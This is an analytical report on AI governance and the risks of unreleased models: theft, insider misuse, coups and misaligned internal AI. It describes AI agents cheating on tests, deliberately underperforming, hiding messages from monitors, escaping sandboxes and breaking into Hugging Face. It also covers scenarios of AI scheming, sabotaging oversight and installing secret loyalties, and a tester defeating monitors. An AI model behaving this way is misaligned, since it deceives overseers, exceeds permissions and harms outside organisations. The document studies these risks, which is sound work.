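SB 1047 would have had the widest reach. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer would have needed security against misuse and unauthorised access. A later California Assembly summary also lists a means of shutting the model down. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, the developer could not have released it or used it "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, except to comply with the law. Read literally, this would have stopped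 a company from using such a model to write its ordinary software, even if no customer had access to the model.

Newsom, by contrast, objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. His position is close to the sector-by-sector view of regulation, and it would leave a developer's own use of a model largely unregulated unless that use counted as high-risk.

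Policymakers in these years considered more than release, but they thought mostly about misuse. The strictest rules on unreleased models concerned theft, because a thief could give the model to the same criminals who could get it through a release. Anthropic judged that an ASL-3 model probably could not get past even simple barriers to stealing its own weights, so its containment measures were chiefly meant to keep people out. Google DeepMind listed speeding up AI research as a dangerous ability, but it described the danger as "misuse" and left AI systems that act against people to a future version of its policy. OpenAI went furthest. It warned that a model able to do AI research entirely by itself "could set off an intelligence explosion", and it wanted dependable evidence of alignment before developing anything so capable.

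### Why the release date appealed

Outsiders can see a release because the company announces it, customers start using the model, and journalists can ask for the test results. Only the company can see when a training run ends or when engineers start assigning work to a new model. A government that wants to act at those moments must first make companies report them, which is why Executive Order 14110 required so many reports, including on the location and power of large computing clusters.

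Officials also knew how to regulate products. A drug company can do a great deal of research before it has to prove to a regulator that a new medicine is fit to sell. A similar rule for AI would leave most research unregulated, which could make it easier for companies to accept. Some were already doing part of what such a rule would require. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluation team that later became METR had tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without help.

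The comparison with drugs has limits. An unreleased model may already be writing code and running experiments, so it could cause harm before release in a way that a medicine nobody has taken can't. Developers also keep retraining a model and connecting it to new tools, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval. Anderljung and colleagues' example of experimental aircraft is a closer comparison, since a prototype can crash before the aircraft carries paying passengers.

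Controls at public release are best suited to preventing misuse, because malicious customers need access to the model and release gives it to them. They are much less suited to preventing harm from misalignment, since a model with its own goals may have had access to the developer's computers for months before release. Misuse was also the danger Amodei asked senators to concentrate on in July 2023.

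### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. For more than a year, the federal government showed little interest in checking models before release.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview made the problem of AI-enabled hacking concrete for governments. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes concern about the model in Washington and Brussels. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements on May 5 under which several leading developers would give the Commerce Department's AI centre access to models before release.

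Trump was due to sign a broader executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump had heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other figures in the technology industry. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to concern about American competitiveness. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days.

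News reports, such as PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), commonly described this as a review before public release. Under the order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government may have a model for at most 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners", whom the government can help to choose. The public might have to wait much longer. This resembles Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, except that the government now gets access first.

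The whole order is about hacking. Officials had 60 days to design a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. Other parts of the order tell agencies to strengthen their own defences and to work with industry, on a voluntary basis, to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs.

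A month's head start helps against hacking because defenders can use it to fix flaws that the model finds. It would do less against biological weapons, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

The new scheme only loosely resembles the Biden rule that Trump had revoked, although PPC Land thought that it "closely mirrors" it. Biden's order required companies to report on models while they were developing them. Trump's order invites them to hand over a model shortly before they share it with others, although they can ask earlier whether a model "under development" will qualify. It also sets a maximum of 30 days for testing, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a *minimum* period.

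The order also doesn't let anyone forbid a release. It expressly rules out using its provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also posted a statement that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, as *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) noted the next day. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. It suggested that the voluntary framework could still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of how companies develop their models.

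## Dangers that arise before release

By early 2025, AI companies' safety policies and the outside groups that examined their models both focused on testing models before public release. In January 2025 METR, one of those groups, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach, which its own past work had followed, was not an adequate way to manage the risk.

A powerful AI model can hurt people who have never used it while it is still on its developer's computers. Someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR compared this to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which requires strong security long before deployment. Car makers crash-test new cars and toy makers check for choking hazards because the buyer is most at risk, and the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from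 malicious customers or very wide use. METR still thought that tests before release were probably necessary, because they can keep customers from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of how to make weapons.

That April, Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, published a much longer argument, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use a growing number of their advanced systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them. They concentrated on the danger that an AI system deceives its developer while doing the developer's research, and the danger that a company, or a few people within it, gains enormous power before outsiders notice. They gave examples of theft and rogue employees but left both out of their scope.

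### Theft of the model

A thief who copies a finished model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while having a model process about 750 words costs less than half a cent. The thief also escapes the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring.

A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can end the dangers of internal use by telling its staff to stop using it. But the weights can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them without strong security, so METR considered training less reversible than either kind of use.

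Thieves can also steal the weights of a model already on sale, but an unreleased model may be worth more to them because it may be better than anything the public can use. Defenders would have had no chance to prepare for it and might not know it existed.

There is little public evidence of actual theft. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had already shared LLaMA with outside researchers, so that leak provides little evidence about whether spies could break into a company's servers.

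RAND relied mostly on expert judgement to answer that question. It interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The possible attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to governments. RAND generally included a method only if someone had used it against other computer systems or most of the experts who commented thought it likely to work soon. The list is good evidence that theft is possible, but not that anyone has stolen a leading company's best model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Chinese theft of an American company's weights was "quite plausible".

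A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a copy is hard to move without anyone noticing, and few employees need the whole file. The ideas behind a model are much easier to take, because an employee can give away a method in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

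The main remedy proposed against theft is to divide up knowledge so that few employees know everything. This helps against spies, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice the company or its AI doing something dangerous. A developer that protects itself well against theft may become harder to check for the other dangers.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee may have access to a model months before the release tests, and may want to misuse it for money, out of political conviction or just to get something done.

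Insiders may also be able to use a version of the model that customers never see. Developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which they have trained to follow every request, including harmful ones, so an insider using one does not need a jailbreak. Stix and colleagues add that a rogue employee could tamper with the training of the next model so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee.

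An employee might also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's request, to make the model always act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues cite a milder case from early 2025. According to reports that an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI seemed to confirm, the system prompt for its Grok 3 model at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had some chance of discovering this because Grok 3 was a public product. They would have much less chance with a model that only xAI's staff could use.

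Unlike with customers, a company knows who its employees are, can check their backgrounds, and can record everything they ask a model to do. Ordinary security should therefore be quite effective against one dishonest engineer. It is much less effective against the people who run the company, because they decide who has access and who reads the records.

### Misaligned AI inside the company

Apollo's argument about misaligned AI depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

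Developers use every new model before anyone else can, at least for a short time, so what matters is how long that gap lasts. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. A long gap can be a sign of caution. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for keeping Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in-house for over a year. But they expect gaps to grow because, once a model can replace scarce researchers, using it to build a better one may be worth more than selling it, and keeping it private also denies it to competitors. Companies still need money from customers, so they may not hold models back for this reason until the models are very good at research.

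Companies will also want these systems to do AI research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that AI would be able to do his whole job by 2029. Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with a rough calculation. Suppose better methods normally make training three times as efficient every year. If AI systems doing research raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. That doubles the speed of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. A company working three times as fast would gain 27-fold in a year and make a normal year's progress in four months. The calculation assumes a speed-up, so it isn't evidence that AI will provide one.

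An AI system that does research needs wide access, because it has to read the company's code, write new code, and run experiments on many chips. If people cannot review its work quickly enough, the company may let it add code to the shared codebase without approval. Stix and colleagues also suspect that internal systems have weaker safeguards, because safeguards often reduce a model's ability and there are no customers to complain. They acknowledge that this is speculation, since companies publish almost nothing about how they use models internally. The point about safeguards is weaker than the one about access, because a company has its own reasons to stop an AI system from damaging its code and can watch its own systems more closely than a customer's.

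A misaligned system with this access could influence the systems that replace it. Stix and colleagues are mainly worried about "scheming", in which an AI pursues an unintended goal secretly and strategically. They imagine a company telling an AI to improve AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, and the company rewards it with more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, it succeeds at its task, and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring and sabotages research that might expose it.

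This is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires that training reward the AI for evading rules more often than people catch and penalise it, and that a habit of cutting corners turn into a long-term plan. In 2025 the evidence for scheming consisted of attempts in controlled experiments that Stix and colleagues call "incompetent". Those experiments showed that models could scheme under some conditions, but not that ordinary training would produce a capable schemer.

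Finally, release tests would come too late. The company would be testing a model that the misaligned system had helped to build, perhaps with tools it had also helped to build. This criticism applies fully only to a developer that tests just before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already promised tests during training. But earlier tests only partly solve the problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave well no matter when it takes place.

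### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Apollo's report, presents a similar argument as a month-by-month story. It draws on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and designs its models to speed up AI research. By January 2027 its latest model, Agent-2, can triple the pace at which the company improves its methods. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The company gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for research.

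In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the AI model Agent-2 in February. Using an insider's login details, its agents take about 4% of the weights from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. China still cannot keep up because it has too few chips to make full use of the model.

Agent-3 follows in March, and OpenBrain soon has 200,000 copies writing code. The company had promised to let Britain's AI institute see its models before deployment, but this covered only external deployment, so the British know nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain releases a smaller version in July. Outside testers get it a week before release and find that, with some retraining, it could help amateurs make biological weapons.

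By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times the speed of human thought. Agent-4 does not share the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it, because training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty. It has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain has already given it chips, influence and the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make this successor loyal to it.

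OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to test the new model, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. When the company's human alignment researchers learn of this, they write a memo explaining their concerns, and a whistleblower gives it to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and AI takes over. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

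Some parts of the story come from forecasts, and Kokotajlo and colleagues chose others so that they could tell it in detail.

| Part of the story | What supports it | How sure its authors are |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best human coders by early 2027 | Argued from a trend: the length of coding tasks AI could handle had been doubling every four months since 2024 | 2027 was the single likeliest year, but their median dates were later, and in July 2025 they moved the model's median back by 1.5 years |
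| AI outperforms all humans at everything within the next year | Argued from estimates of how long people would take, shortened for AI's help | It could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower |
| Models reason in a form that people cannot read | Assumed, with technical reasons why companies might choose it | If their reasoning stays readable, misalignment is much easier to notice |
| Agent-4 turns against its developer | Assumed: one hypothesis among several about what training produces | They have "a lot of uncertainty", and researchers do not agree |
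| One company leads, with China close behind | Assumed as the setting | The story depicts one of many possible futures |

In August 2026 Eli Lifland explained the method on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, although adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. The scenario is therefore weak as a forecast of particular events, but more useful for showing how the dangers affect one another. For example, the theft in February makes the company and the government less willing to stop in October. The scenario is not separate support for Apollo's argument, because Stix and colleagues cite its estimates of how much AI will speed up research.

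### The argument against secrecy

The public learns about OpenBrain's Agent-4 only from a leak. Kokotajlo argued that real companies would be similarly secretive in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he published in April 2025 after leaving it in draft for a year. He guessed that companies were then announcing new abilities three to nine months after achieving them. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public outcry, faster competitors and a government shutdown. The Manhattan Project also hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding.

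Kokotajlo expected a company to tell the White House, however. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, whereas one who already knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were trustworthy. The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether their first test might set fire to the atmosphere, but Kokotajlo expected the AGI project to have equally serious arguments that would be harder to settle by calculation. Some faults in an AI system would lead it to stop people from noticing them, and a single such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He would rather have thousands of outside scientists looking for these faults.

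Kokotajlo once thought that openness would start a race that somebody careless would win. By 2025 he thought that competitors were already going about as fast as they could and that China would find out anyway. He noted that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He therefore proposed that companies keep the model weights secure but tell the public what their best systems can do, and let outsiders study those systems and criticise the safety case.

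He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and says he is not confident in his conclusion. The comparison with Stalin supports openness towards the American public only if the main competitor already has good spies. Other American companies may know much less than China does, and an announcement that a method works could save them months. That is a reason to publish what a system can do and how the company tested it, but not how the company built it.

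### Seizing power with AI

Kokotajlo's second objection to secrecy was that if the few people in charge built AGI that obeyed them, they could use it to take over the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They thought that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials were the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They were writing about future systems better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

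Today, anyone who seizes power needs help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. A head of state might insist that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. AI systems could also run surveillance, censorship and much of the economy, so the new ruler would not need people's cooperation afterwards either.

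That form of loyalty is open, so others might object to it in time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe *secret* loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to build the next model so that it secretly serves the chief executive. Each model would then pass the loyalty on to its successor, until the army or the civil service bought a system that had it. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Those experiments make a hidden loyalty credible in a single model, but passing it reliably through several generations without any tester finding it would be much harder.

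A small group might also gain access to far better AI than anyone else has. It could use its systems to plan propaganda, find loopholes in a constitution, design weapons or hack the army's robots. It might not need to control most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Stix and colleagues warn that outsiders might miss the signs. If AI improves itself through better software alone, the company doesn't need to build huge new data centres that others could see.

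Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these mechanisms in a short story about Nathan Reeves, whom the United States government puts in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He does not start out wanting to rule, but he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems build a secret loyalty to himself into every new system. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. The government had created the project to keep a dangerous technology in safe hands, and people often give the same reason for limiting advanced AI to a few organisations.

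The head of an AI company attempting a coup of this kind could change the safeguards that an outsider would have to get past. Refusals, identity checks and release tests are therefore little use against such a coup unless somebody outside the leader's control can enforce them. A coup leader also depends much more on having a better model than the people who would resist have, whereas an outsider can do terrible damage with a model that thousands of other people have.

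An AI-enabled coup puts a person in charge rather than an AI, and it works only if AI systems obey the wrong person, whereas an AI takeover requires systems that disobey. A method that made AI perfectly obedient would therefore reduce the danger of a takeover but could increase the danger of a coup. Some measures help against both, such as searching models for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do, and preventing insiders from tampering with training.

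Online readers of *AI-Enabled Coups* disputed whether preventing coups is always worthwhile. Davidson had argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by AI, but that preventing coups deserved more work even if they were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One reader replied that if a coup destroyed 10% of the future's value and AI takeover destroyed all of it, a coup that ended the AI race would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%.

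The best answer in the discussion was that a coup succeeds only if AI systems obey its leader, and AI takeover would be less likely in that case anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of AI takeover is 20% overall but only 5% when AI systems are that obedient. The coup then loses 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. An attempted coup would also give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take over, because the leader could not rely on other people to monitor the system.

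Much of the danger still depends on armies and governments handing essential work to AI. Until they do, a coup leader needs willing soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect military leaders to be cautious but think that competition between countries could rush them. Another reader warned that a government worried about coups might respond by putting its own allies in charge of the AI companies.

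### Objections to the argument

METR and Apollo were mostly writing about systems later than those of 2025, and Stix and colleagues limited their report to highly advanced ones. The objection that present systems are too weak to pose these dangers was therefore a good reply in 2025 to anyone who expected a takeover that year, but not to these reports. The dangers also require different levels of ability. A dishonest employee needs only a model that is good at hacking, while a misaligned system would have to deceive experts for months to control its successors. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, which shows that internal use can cause harm before AGI but is much weaker evidence for the danger of a long, secret plan.

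Automated research may also speed up progress less than its proponents expect. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests require chips, which a company cannot copy as easily as software. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet the company's methods improve only four times as fast. Later in the scenario, a tenfold gain in methods speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, because roughly half of all progress comes from adding more chips. Actual evidence so far suggests that AI is making research faster without replacing researchers. METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, but expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written on their own.

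Slow progress would make it harder for one company to leave everyone else behind. A reader commenting on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* wrote that a secret explosion seems to need a sudden jump in ability, and expected a lot of competition. Both points weaken the case for worrying about a secret takeover or a coup by a company with a huge lead. They have little bearing on the risks of theft, a rogue employee or an AI system that damages its developer's work.

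The most practical objection is that internal use is a safe way to find faults. The staff are experts, there are few of them, and they can switch a model off before it reaches millions of people. In 2026, OpenAI's staff found failures that its tests had missed. But the safety of internal use depends on what the model can access. Trying a new system on a closed network with old data is cautious, but letting it edit the code for its own monitoring is not, even if every user works for the company. Staff are also more likely to notice clumsy failures than deliberate deception. The objection supports beginning with limited internal use, but it doesn't justify treating internal use as though nothing had yet been deployed.

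### The older fear of a secret project

Much of this argument already appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In both, the danger arises inside the developer, AI speeds up AI research, a small lead may turn into a large one, and a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

But Yudkowsky was writing in 2008 about a hypothetical project, while METR and Apollo were writing about companies with thousands of employees, paying customers and competitors only months behind. In the older scenario, a single program rewrote itself, perhaps in days. Agent-4 is many copies of a model that together run experiments and design their replacement over several weeks, while people who can still read some of the warning signs argue about what to do. Outsiders can regulate a process like this, for example by setting rules on who may use the model, what it may change and who must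 be told about problems.

The older argument about AI danger focused mainly on what a machine would want, but theft, insider misuse and coups depend on what people want and can happen even if the machine does exactly as they say. This undermines the old plan of having a careful team build AGI first. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that he had once believed in that plan as a way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI, but he now thinks that even the good people would be tempted to seize it.

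## What was found inside AI companies in 2026

The 2025 warnings about unreleased AI relied on controlled experiments, expert judgement and forecasts. In 2026 an outside group examined models that four companies were using internally, and models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

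METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the motive, means and opportunity to do so.

METR found that agents facing very hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to succeed, or to look as if they had. In the 80,000 Hours video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin describes a programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. Another model got hold of the answer key and deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. An agent that is running out of computing power has a similar reason to take more, since it needs the power to finish its task. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had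 done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote 16 plans that would defeat Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell them apart. Some agents tried to hide messages in a code that the monitoring model could read just as easily. Wiblin also mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four attempts.

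To study opportunity, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses as he found them. But a real model would have had to plan in its chain of thought, and METR thought the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read his notes. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks. Anthropic was the only company to host such a tester, so its weaknesses may be no worse than other companies'.

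METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that, for the time being, the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

These findings support some premises behind the 2025 warnings better than others. Apollo Research could only guess that internal systems had wide access and weak safeguards, and METR found both at Anthropic. But no model METR tested was capable of the long, patient plot that Apollo also described. METR depended on the companies' cooperation, and each company could approve which of its own non-public evidence appeared in the report.

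### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets for others to use. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

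OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to cut the test computers off from the internet, but the agents found a way out.

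| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the shared system during a test, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the shared system, and take it offline |
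| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

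OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the break-in began. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what its models had done. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which is more troubling than the delay. It says in its technical report that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although one of its teams had seen such messages in May.

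The company was using AI to monitor the chain of thought in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the records, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, on their own computers. OpenAI had switched off its own controls against misuse for the test, so in this attack such controls hindered only the victim.

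### Why the agents did it

The agents were apparently trying to score well. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky methods.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a general method of cheating within four hours. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obviously obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason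 in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's own version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to get past, and most of the agents already had answers it would have accepted.

Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. When staff rebuilt the shared system in July, they deleted the agents' messages, but the model kept the habits it had learned, and within days agents had set up another message board.

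Some agents read the messages and left, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it recognised that it should not damage a real company's systems, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its models were too willing to take instructions from one another.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. They were not asked to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it is not an independent finding.

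OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and by late August it had paused some of its training. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 reported three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet.

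In another case, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards off and had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*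 (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 was a small model that customers had been using since 2025, so a company's own use of AI can cause at least minor trouble without a secret or especially powerful model.

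### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, issued in August 2026, argued that the company's models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds. For misalignment that was already known or that appeared only in certain contexts, Anthropic considered catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use inside the company.

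On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples it had left out of the public version.

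The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning matters more than their verdict. If a company is safe mainly because its models can't yet do serious damage, it becomes less safe with each better model unless its safeguards also improve.

### What to call the July incident

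OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended", and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the attack an "accidental hack". It was an accident in the broad sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. But the word suits Anthropic's four break-ins better, because Claude's instructions had told it that nothing it could reach was real. OpenAI's agents, however, had good evidence that they had left the test. One noted in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to trying to find a solution.

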